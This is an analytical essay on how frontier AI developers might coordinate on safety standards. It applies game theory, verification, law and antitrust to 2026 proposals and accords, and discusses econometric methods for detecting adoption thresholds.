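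On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps, sorted by how much each depends on others. First, every leading developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei left the second and third steps to coordination, and wrote that parts of the second would need government support because of legal obstacles.

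The first step is a partial option because a company could admit evaluators and still develop at full speed. The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes. If admitting them lowers a developer's payoff by 0.3 in the running example, a developer that admits them and otherwise hedges gets 6.7 if nobody follows, whereas one that joined fully would get 0. Admitting evaluators is therefore a much safer first move than slowing down, and if their reports are informative, it makes slowing down less risky for everyone else later.

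Sam Altman of OpenAI called the proposal a "great idea" and said that his company would follow. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably to the essay on the day it appeared. Within hours, one company had moved publicly and a rival had promised to match it, much as in the version of the stag hunt in which players choose in turn. But OpenAI had promised to match the access for evaluators, and no company had yet slowed down for another to follow.

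Mark Zuckerberg of Meta dissented, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and citing Meta's own decision to delay a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If companies will hold back unsafe models individually, as he suggests, they have no coordination problem to solve. Otherwise, his reluctance matters much more for a limit that needs every leading developer than for one that could work without Meta.

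### The White House accord

On 29 September, Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on what the administration now calls "super intelligence". Mascellino (2026) summarises it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and make an independent board committee responsible for the results.

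The accord requires less of its signatories than Amodei's second step would. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". It names no common auditor or single method of testing (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), none of its four layers limits the pace of development, and it takes effect without a minimum number of signatories. A company can therefore honour it and fall only slightly behind rivals that ignore it, so signing reveals little about whether the company would accept a more demanding standard.

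Zuckerberg signed the accord and called it a starting point for industry-wide standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The chief executives of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might later become law. Those meetings could matter more than the four layers, because the companies could agree there on what an auditor should test and how to report the results to each other.

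### Longer delays if everyone is bound

The companies made further statements on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their own successors, and regulation of the overall pace. He also listed measures that Anthropic was already taking on its own.

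UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security. Smaller research projects continued during the delay, which recovered some of the lost time. More than 100 employees were also moving from capabilities work to safety and related work.

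Anthropic's own waiting period is shorter than the one it wants for all developers. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company now waits 14 days after training a model before using it for research on the capabilities of the next one. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days. We would expect this gap from a company that will accept a short delay alone and a longer one if its rivals must accept it too. The gap is not conclusive evidence, because Anthropic describes the 14-day wait as experimental and may simply be starting with a short one.

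OpenAI's proposal differed from Anthropic's. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence and for developers to prove their safeguards before crossing each new level. *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article, contrasts both statements with the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay, which had passed without new laws or real enforcement.

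Amodei still rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology will bring great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, but Anthropic alone would judge when it applied. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His answer would show whether he objects only to pausing alone, which coordination could solve, or to any pause at all.

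### Verification

Embedded evaluators, conditional pledges and laws all make a joint standard easier to reach, but in different ways. In the running example, evaluators change what a developer believes about its rivals but not the payoffs.

Suppose a developer is 40 per cent confident that its rival is keeping to a standard. Evaluators clear all rivals that comply and catch half of those that do not. A clean report raises the developer's confidence to about 57 per cent, still below the 70 per cent it needs. The evaluators would have to catch about 71 per cent of violators for a clean report to be enough.

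The quality of evaluators' access therefore matters. According to thezvi, the companies have given evaluators some access but not the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect intellectual property. He also doubts that mandatory risk reports would reveal much about a company determined to game them. Rivals must also trust the evaluator. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. Even an honest evaluator may fail to reassure competitors if it depends on the company it inspects for that much income.

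Verification is harder between countries. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that the 1963 test ban treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei's proposals for international agreement allow for this difficulty. He thinks a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on self-improving systems harder still.

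### Pledges that wait for others

A developer could also sign an *assurance contract*, a pledge that takes effect only if enough others sign. For example, a contract between two developers could commit both to the joint action if both sign, and otherwise leave them free to hedge.

| | Other signs | Other does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 10 | 7 |
| **Do not sign** | 7 | 7 |

The contract removes the payoff of 0 for joining alone. A developer that signs can gain 3 and cannot lose anything, so it no longer needs to be 70 per cent confident that the other will join. If negotiating the contract reduces each signatory's payoff by 0.3, a 10 per cent chance that the other will sign is enough to justify negotiating.

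The contract works only if signatories comply. A developer that complies while its partner secretly cheats still gets 0, so it must be 70 per cent sure that a rival who has signed will comply. The contract removes the doubt about who will sign, but verification has to address the remaining doubt about compliance.

An enforceable contract could even solve the prisoner's dilemma from the start of the report. In that game, a player who hedges against a joiner gets 12, but refusing to sign the contract releases the other player too, so the refuser gets only 7. With more developers, the minimum number of signatures matters. If four out of five are enough, the fifth can stay out and profit from the others' restraint. Requiring all five prevents this but lets any one of them block the agreement.

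None of the 2026 pledges takes this form. Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators applied immediately, and the accord has no minimum number of participants. The safety frameworks do contain conditions that refer to rivals, but their safeguards apply from the start and may lapse after a rival falls short, so a careful developer can lose ground before it notices the rival's failure.

### Law

Amodei argues that only legislation can ensure that everyone complies. A penalty for ignoring the standard reduces the payoff from hedging, which lowers the critical belief. The table shows by how much in the running example and in its prisoner's dilemma version.

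| Expected penalty for hedging | Running example | Prisoner's dilemma version |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | Hedge whatever the other does |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | Join whatever the other does | Join whatever the other does |

A moderate penalty turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, where trust and verification begin to matter. Trust becomes unnecessary only when the penalty exceeds 7. These are expected penalties, so a fine of 8 that regulators impose half the time counts as 4. Amodei would go further than fines and let regulators block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. If regulators could enforce such a ban, developers would no longer have the hedge available.

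Existing liability law may already reduce the hedge's payoff. Williams and colleagues point out that a company can hardly claim harm was unforeseeable if it recognised the risk, adopted a safeguard and then weakened it because a competitor had done the same. Amodei wants any new law to leave this liability intact, so that a company that complied with the law could still be liable for failing to take reasonable care. He treats international agreement as a separate step because an American law would do little to change the payoffs of a developer in China.

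### When cooperation looks like collusion

An agreement among competitors to improve their products more slowly may violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption before working on safety.

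Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that a coordinated slowdown would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down by itself but object to competitors agreeing to do so. As evidence, they cite the July statement and the executives' replies to Amodei. Stan (2026) notes in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they built the complaint from such public remarks.

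Praising a rival's essay falls short of agreeing to restrict output, so the claim may fail. But the suit shows a conflict between the law and the theory. A promise to slow down if a rival does too helps coordination because it is conditional, but the condition also makes it resemble an illegal bargain. An assurance contract would be an explicit agreement. The legally safest course is to slow down alone, which has a payoff of 0 in the running example if nobody follows.

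Even a modest legal risk can deter joint action. If companies that slow down together each expect to lose 1 in damages and legal fees, the payoff from joint action is 9 and the critical belief rises from 0.7 to about 0.78. If they each expect to lose 3, slowing down together is no better than hedging. Antitrust law also discourages the kind of conversation that greatly increased joint action in laboratory stag hunts.

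Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether the companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and set out how safety talks could proceed in the meantime. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate on whether existing law already allows genuine safety cooperation or whether the agencies should issue clearer guidance. The answer probably depends largely on what the companies want to agree on. A shared method for testing models restricts competition less directly than a shared limit on how fast models may improve, and Amodei's second step includes both.

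### Who gains from a joint standard

A payoff-dominant outcome can be bad for people outside the game, because the payoff table covers only the players. Two firms that fix prices may reach their best joint outcome at their customers' expense. Similarly, a safety standard that suits the leading AI companies could harm smaller competitors and users.

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while firms that make many small custom models cannot. Fixed costs do take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. A $20 million audit takes 0.2 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion a year, and 40 per cent at one that earns $50 million.

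Limiting the rules to the most advanced developers would avoid much of this harm, and Amodei's September essay spoke of regulating "frontier" companies. But some safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their protections. Including small developers may entrench the leaders, but exempting them lets them catch up while the leaders wait, which gives the leaders less reason to comply.

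Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but denies that the industry should regulate itself. He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow it. A leader has an interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. Such rules could still benefit outsiders, who would also suffer if an unsafe system caused a disaster, but the leader's interest is a reason to let someone other than the leading companies set the standard.

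The companies' public support may also be cheap talk, subject to Aumann's objection to promises. Calling for a law is somewhat better evidence of a developer's intentions than a promise, because the law would restrain that developer too. But a leading developer might welcome a law that hurts its competitors more than itself, and a developer risks little by calling for a law it doubts will pass.

Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to dismiss, because the company gave up time that its competitors could use. It is also hard for outsiders to estimate how much the delay set Anthropic back, because they cannot see how much progress the smaller research projects preserved, or whether the company would have needed some of those weeks anyway to fix the more than 18,000 internal security flaws it says it has dealt with.

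## What evidence would reveal a threshold

Suppose eight AI developers adopt the same safety standard over five quarters. One adopts in the first quarter, one in the second, three in the third, two in the fourth and one in the fifth. This looks like the cascade in Granovetter's crowd, where each group of adopters brings in the next. The dates fit a cascade exactly if one developer has a threshold of 0, one has 1, three have 2, two have 5 and one has 7.

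Other accounts fit the same dates. A government could have passed a law beforehand, and the developers could have taken between one and five quarters to comply. Or each developer could have adopted when its own models became dangerous enough to worry it, which could have happened at about the same time for all of them because they use similar methods. In neither case would a developer's decision have depended on what its rivals did.

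Developers can also respond to each other without having thresholds. Suppose that every quarter, each developer that has not yet adopted looks at one randomly chosen rival and adopts if that rival has. A developer's chance of adopting then rises in equal steps with the number of adopters, with no jump.

| Adopters at the start of the quarter | New adopters in the example | Average number under random copying |
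|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.0 |

With two adopters at the start, random copying would add three or more others about 23 per cent of the time, so even the burst in the third quarter would not be surprising.

The spread of safety frameworks poses the same problem. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that companies began publishing these frameworks in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to publish one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four more joined later, and twelve had done so by December 2025. Pressure from governments could explain the promises, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework. But the summit could also have helped companies coordinate by showing each that the others planned to publish. The publication dates are consistent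 with both explanations.

### The reflection problem

The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (Manski, 2006) compares it to watching a person and a mirror image move together. Someone who knew nothing about optics or human behaviour could not tell, however long they watched, whether the image moves the person, the person moves the image, or something else moves both.

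In *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, Manski (1991) distinguishes several reasons why members of a group may behave alike. A developer might adopt a standard because its rivals have adopted it, which is an *endogenous effect*. It might adopt because of what its rivals are like, such as having cautious investors, which is an *exogenous effect*. The developers might also resemble each other or face the same conditions, but only an endogenous effect can produce a cascade.

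A small version of Manski's model shows why data on behaviour may not separate these reasons. Let y be a developer's spending on safety, m the average spending of the group, and z the pressure that customers put on the developer. Suppose that

y = βm + γz,

where β measures the influence of the group and γ the direct effect of customers. If all developers face the same pressure, they all spend the same amount, so m equals y and y = γz/(1 − β). An observer who finds that one more unit of pressure raises spending by 2 learns only that γ/(1 − β) = 2. Perhaps customers have an effect of 2 and developers ignore each other. Perhaps customers have an effect of 1 and β is 0.5, so that mutual influence doubles it.

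Pressuring only some of the developers would distinguish the two cases. Suppose regulators choose half of a large group at random and apply one unit of pressure to them.

| | Developers under pressure | Other developers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2, β = 0 | +2 | 0 | +1 |
| γ = 1, β = 0.5 | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1 |

The average is the same in both rows. The evidence of influence comes entirely from the developers that the regulators left alone.

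Evidence that people influence each other does not establish that there is a threshold. With β at 0.5, a direct effect of 1 grows only to 2, and spending returns to its old level once the pressure ends. A group can have two stable outcomes only if, over some range, the response is steep enough that one extra adopter brings in more than one other.

Manski also shows that researchers who do not know whom people compare themselves with cannot work it out from behaviour alone. A study of eight American developers would go wrong if some were mainly watching Chinese rivals. A developer also cannot respond to safety work that it never sees. Cohen-Cole (2004) finds that the reflection problem can disappear in models of this kind if people care about several groups at once, but researchers would still need to know which groups those were.

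### When the same payoffs allow several outcomes

Estimating payoffs from behaviour is harder still in a coordination game, because the payoffs do not fully determine what people do. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) illustrates this with an example by the economist Boyan Jovanovic, which also applies to two developers deciding whether to adopt a standard. Each developer's cost of adopting is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Adopting brings a developer a benefit of Δ, but only if the other adopts too.

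Neither adopting is always stable. Both adopting is stable as well if both costs are below Δ, which happens with probability Δ². If pairs that could go either way adopt with probability s, the share of all pairs that adopt is sΔ². An observer who sees 16 per cent of pairs adopting cannot tell which of these two situations produced the figure:

| Benefit Δ | Pairs for which adoption is stable | Share of those pairs that adopt |
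|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 25% |

The two situations call for different policies. In the first, every pair that can sustain adoption already does, so reassuring developers about each other would not raise adoption. In the second, reassurance could raise it from 16 to 64 per cent without changing anyone's payoffs.

The data do not give the value of Δ, but it must be at least 0.4 because s cannot exceed 1. De Paula describes how econometricians use such bounds when they do not want to assume which outcome people will select. They can narrow the range by adding assumptions about selection, but a wrong assumption will distort the estimated payoffs. A new policy may also change which outcome people expect.

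de Paula also explains an approach that Elie Tamer developed in 2003. It needs some condition that affects only one player's payoff and is sometimes so extreme that this player's choice is certain. The other player then faces an ordinary decision, which reveals that player's payoffs. In a study of airlines by Federico Ciliberto and Tamer, longer routes strongly discouraged Southwest from entering but not the traditional carriers, so very long routes came close to showing how the traditional carriers behave when Southwest stays out. A law that bound a single AI developer could serve the same purpose. But the method relies on unusual cases and therefore needs a great many games, while there is only one AI industry.

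The timing of decisions can also help reveal a threshold. De Paula and Bo Honoré studied pairs of people who each choose when to act, for example when to adopt a technology. In their model, more than one outcome is possible only when both act at the same moment, so decisions made at different times are easier to interpret. All six companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 did so on the same day, so we can learn little from the dates about how they respond to each other.

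Having several possible outcomes can even make payoffs easier to estimate. Manski points out that groups in the same circumstances can then behave differently, which is the kind of variation the reflection problem usually removes.

### Signs of a threshold and signs of a band

Some patterns are stronger evidence of a threshold or a band than a burst of adoption is, because they are harder to explain any other way. These patterns are evidence of different things, and a researcher would have to rule out an alternative explanation for each.

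| Pattern | What it suggests | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One more adopter causes a sudden jump in others' willingness to adopt | An adoption threshold | A legal deadline fell at the same time |
| Similar groups settle at either low or high adoption | A band of conditions with two stable outcomes | The groups differ in some way that nobody measured |
| A developer needs more confidence to join than to stay | A band in which past choices persist | Its costs changed after it joined |
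| Developers respond more to public news than to equally accurate private news | Strategic uncertainty, with a cut-off that depends on what others know | Investors and regulators heard the public news too |
| Developers choose a partial measure at middling levels of confidence | A band in which a partial option is best | The partial measure was a step in preparing for the full one |
| More precise information changes a developer's choice but not its best estimate | A band that comes from imprecise beliefs | The information also changed its view of the danger |

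An example from de Paula shows how far apart two clusters can lie. Two players with identical payoffs and some private information each join with the same probability, which can be about 5 per cent, about 20 per cent or nearly 100 per cent. Suppose half of the pairs settle on the lowest probability and half on the highest. About 52 per cent of players then join, and both members join in 50 per cent of pairs, compared with 27 per cent if all players chose independently. Within each cluster the players' choices are independent, so the extra matching arises because there are two clusters. The matching is good evidence of two clusters only if the players' private circumstances are unrelated, because a shared shock would also produce matching choices.

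Developers can join and leave a group at different points because of switching costs or because of their expectations of each other. Their stated beliefs would help to distinguish these causes. With the switching cost of 1 from the earlier example, a developer would report a confidence above 0.8 when it joined and below 0.6 when it left. If developers report about 0.7 both times, they stay in the group because of their expectations of each other rather than switching costs.

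Comparing public and private news requires two equally accurate pieces of news. In the global game, suppose that a public forecast of the hedge's value and each player's private reading both have a standard deviation of 4 points. When the forecast is 5, a player joins after a private reading below 5. If the forecast falls to 4.5, that cut-off rises to about 9.2. Someone who only wanted to know whether the hedge was worth less than 5 would weigh the two sources equally, so their cut-off would rise only to 5.5. The forecast moves the players' cut-off about eight times as far because they also use it to judge what the others expect.

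An evaluator could look for this difference by sometimes briefing each developer on a new danger separately and in confidence, and sometimes briefing them all together. The facts about the danger should be of similar weight each time. Keeping both kinds of briefing private would also prevent investors and regulators from hearing the news and confounding the comparison.

### Tipping points in American neighbourhoods

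The best-known attempt to find tipping points in ordinary data concerns residential segregation. In Schelling's 1971 model, white residents leave a neighbourhood as its minority share rises. Each departure raises that share further and may prompt others to leave. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, tested for this in US census data from 1970 to 2000. Their data covered 35,000 to 40,000 neighbourhoods (census tracts) in each decade, across more than 100 metropolitan areas.

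The main difficulty in detecting a threshold is that nobody knows beforehand where it is. A researcher who searches noisy data for the largest jump will always find one, even if there is no threshold. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent.

To deal with this, Card and colleagues split each city's tracts at random and used two-thirds of them to locate the most likely tipping point. One method was to find the break that best fitted the changes in white population. The other, which they preferred, was to find the minority share at which a tract's white population was growing at the city's average rate. They then looked for a jump at that point in the remaining third of the tracts.

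| Decade | Average tipping point, minority share | Jump in white population growth at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 12% | −12 points |
| 1980–1990 | 14% | −14 points |
| 1990–2000 | 14% | −7 points |

The jumps are large and statistically clear. They are measured as percentages of a tract's total population at the start of the decade, after adjustment for income, unemployment, housing and transport. Tipping points were also higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant attitudes, as the model predicts. But not every city showed a break. In Pittsburgh in the 1980s, the relationship was a smooth V. The result for the 1990s is also weaker, since the jump shrank to 3.6 points and was no longer statistically significant when the curve and jump could differ by city.

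An apparent jump in the data may also be a steep slope. Card and colleagues note that a large enough shock will tip a neighbourhood just below the tipping point, and that tipping points may vary within a city. Both effects would make a true break look more gradual. The researchers count a steep fall over a narrow range as tipping, which is reasonable with thousands of tracts but would be hard to check with eight companies.

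Easterly (2009), in *Empirics of Strategic Interdependence*, used the same census data and came to the opposite conclusion. He argues that instability at one point is necessary for Schelling's account but not sufficient, because the account also predicts where neighbourhoods go next. Neighbourhoods with a white share above the tipping point should stay white or become whiter, and those below it should lose most of their white residents. Easterly fitted a smooth curve to the change in white share over the whole thirty years and found the largest falls in mostly white neighbourhoods. When he let the curve's height vary between 202 metropolitan areas, only one, Johnson City in Tennessee, had a tipping point.

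His method also has weaknesses. It fits a smooth curve, which cannot reproduce a sudden drop, and moving the curve up or down for each city does not allow the drop to occur at different minority shares in different cities. The minority population was growing quickly nationwide, so the white share could fall in a neighbourhood that was not tipping. In a follow-up study, Card and his co-authors found that tipping was one-sided. Neighbourhoods beyond the tipping point lost white residents, while those below it attracted both white and minority residents. Easterly's results are strong evidence against the two-sided version of Schelling's model but compatible with the one-sided version.

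Easterly also warns that a jump can stop partway. Suppose a third of white residents would leave a neighbourhood that was less than 30 per cent white, another third would leave below 60 per cent, and the last third below 90 per cent. The neighbourhood then has three tipping points and four stable mixtures, and passing one tipping point takes it only to the next mixture. Similarly, a sudden rise from two adopters to four among AI developers would not imply that the other four were about to follow.

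### Changing the size of a committed minority

An experimenter can avoid the reflection problem by controlling what some members of the group do. In a 2018 experiment on social conventions, Damon Centola and co-authors planted a minority who always used a new convention, and varied its size between groups. Because the researchers set this size, it could not reflect the other members' preferences. The researchers found that minorities above a critical size could overturn the established convention.

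A simple model shows what determines the critical size of a committed minority. Suppose that in every round, each uncommitted person in a large population observes a few others at random and adopts the convention most of them follow. The old and new conventions are equally good, and everyone except the committed minority starts with the old one.

| People observed | Committed share needed to overturn the old convention |
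|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 11 | 24% |

People who observe only a few others are more likely to see an unrepresentative sample in which the new convention has a majority, so a smaller minority is enough to establish it. The critical share therefore depends on how many others people observe, and researchers can't assume that a share measured in one setting applies in another.

The critical share also depends on the payoffs. In the running example, a person who observes five others should join only if at least four of them have joined, since three out of five is less than 70 per cent. The committed share then has to be about 40 per cent instead of 17. Adopting a costly safety standard is more like this case than like a choice between two equally good conventions, so a critical share from an experiment on conventions would probably be too low for AI developers.

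Companies that will keep a standard whatever their rivals do could serve as the committed minority. But they choose that role themselves, often for reasons that also affect other companies, so studying them lacks the main advantage of an experiment, in which the researcher assigns the role.

### Eight developers

Card and colleagues could use some tracts to locate a threshold and set aside thousands more to test it. With eight AI developers, the same split would leave five for locating a threshold and three for testing it.

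Suppose an observer knows only the order in which eight developers adopted. If nothing else changed in the meantime, the first to adopt must have had a threshold of 0. The second had a threshold of 0 or 1, because it may have been willing from the start and needed time to prepare. The third could have had 0, 1 or 2, and so on. The order is compatible with 40,320 sets of thresholds. If the first developer had refused, the other seven would still have adopted if every threshold was 0, but none would have adopted if the thresholds ran from 0 to 7.

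Dates help if developers can adopt within a quarter of wanting to. In the example at the start of this section, call the developers A to H in order of adoption. F and G did not move when they could see two adopters, but did when they could see five, so their thresholds were 3, 4 or 5. H waited at five and moved at seven, so its threshold was 6 or 7. The other five thresholds follow exactly from the dates, which leaves 18 possible sets. Here are two of them:

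| | A | B | C, D, E | F, G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Second set | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 7 |

Both sets produce the same sequence, but they would have produced different results if E had refused to take part. In either case, four developers would have adopted by the third quarter. With the first set, F and G would then have followed, and then H, for a total of seven, while with the second, adoption would have stopped at four.

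With so few developers, researchers would also find it hard to tell a step from a smooth curve. Suppose they observe eight similar developers once each. The first has no rivals that have adopted, the second has one, and so on up to seven. Under the step theory, a developer has a 10 per cent chance of adopting if fewer than four rivals have adopted and a 90 per cent chance otherwise. Under the smooth theory, the chance rises from 10 to 90 per cent by an equal amount with each additional rival. Both theories predict four adoptions on average.

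| Result | Probability under the step | Probability under the smooth curve |
|---|---|---|
| The first four decline and the last four adopt | 43% | 7% |
| The same, except that the developer with three adopting rivals also adopts | 4.8% | 5.6% |

The first result is the clearest possible evidence for a step. Someone who had thought the two theories equally likely would raise the step's probability to 86 per cent, which is far from conclusive. If just one developer turns out to have decided differently, the evidence slightly favours the smooth curve.

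A count of adopters could easily be off by one company. METR counted twelve published safety frameworks in December 2025, while Williams and colleagues had counted thirteen organisations with one by October. The number also depends on how adoption is defined. Of METR's twelve frameworks, nine set capability thresholds and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Better data

The most direct approach is to ask each developer, "Would you adopt if k others did?" for every k from 0 to 7. If the answer changes only once, from no to yes, the first k that gets a yes is the developer's stated threshold. A neutral party should collect the answers confidentially so that developers do not adjust them to impress or pressure each other.

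Such answers could reveal stable levels of adoption that behaviour would never show. Suppose that, of eight developers, four would adopt if at least three others did, two if at least six others did, and two only if all seven others did. Nobody would adopt first, so an observer would see no adoption, even though adoption by the first four or by all eight would also be stable. If instead the thresholds were spread evenly from 0 to 7, the share of developers willing to adopt would rise in a straight line as others adopted, even though each developer had a sharp threshold. A smooth curve for the group is therefore not evidence that its members lack thresholds.

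Companies may not tell the truth even under seal, particularly if a generous answer has no consequences for them. Making the answers binding would help. The neutral party could put the standard into force for the largest group whose conditions were all met, which is all eight in the first example. The questions resemble those that Heinemann and colleagues used to measure strategic uncertainty, where participants' answers affected their pay.

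Researchers should also ask each developer how likely it thinks its rivals are to adopt, and how dangerous it thinks the technology is. If a developer adopts after becoming more confident that its rivals will adopt, while its view of the danger stays the same, a shared change in beliefs about the danger cannot explain its decision. Manski criticises economists for assuming what people expect when they could measure it. Stated beliefs can be wrong or insincere, but in Szkup and Trevino's experiment they helped explain behaviour that the standard theory had not predicted.

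Records of compliance need dates, and someone other than the company should verify them. A company may start following a policy long before or months after publishing it. The date rivals learned of the compliance also matters, because they cannot respond to it before then.

An evaluator could control that date by staggering disclosure. Suppose one developer has begun to comply and the evaluator tells four of its eight rivals, chosen at random, a few months before the other four. If the news has no influence and exactly four rivals adopt in that time, the chance that all four are in the informed group is 1 in 70. The chance that at least three are in the informed group is 24 per cent, so the strength of the evidence again depends heavily on one company. Repeating the exercise with several standards would provide more evidence. The evaluator would also have to measure adoption before the uninformed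 rivals heard the news from the informed ones.

Several standards would also let researchers see the effect of different numbers of adopters, which two-player experiments cannot show. In the race that Fernández Domingos and Han studied, people tended to act unsafely after their opponent had, but each had only one opponent, so the researchers could not learn whether a second or third unsafe opponent would have mattered more than the first.

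Finally, researchers need to record withdrawals, because a list of adoptions shows only what it takes to bring developers in. If one developer withdraws for an unrelated reason, such as a change of owner, the others' reactions show how many partners each needs in order to stay.

### Results that would count against a threshold

A developer that gave the same sealed answer however many others adopted would have no threshold within the group. If it always answered yes, it would not need coordination. If it answered no even when all seven others adopted, it would either be in a prisoner's dilemma or think the standard was not worth having.

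Repeated disclosures that had no effect would also count against a threshold, if the developers who received them believed them. If developers adopted at the same rate whether or not they knew about their rivals' compliance, a law or a shared view of the danger would better explain any burst of adoption. If a developer's willingness to adopt rose by about the same amount with each additional rival, that would be evidence against a sharp threshold for that developer. Researchers would need many observations of each developer to show this, because an average over developers with different thresholds can also rise steadily.

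Temporary support can test whether a group has two stable outcomes. Suppose two of eight developers have adopted a standard, and an insurer's guarantee raises the number to six. If adoption falls back to two when the guarantee ends, six was not stable. But adoption by all eight could still be stable, because the six developers who had not adopted at first might each take part only if all seven rivals do. To rule that out, the insurer would have to bring in all eight, and adoption would then have to fall back to two when the guarantee ended.
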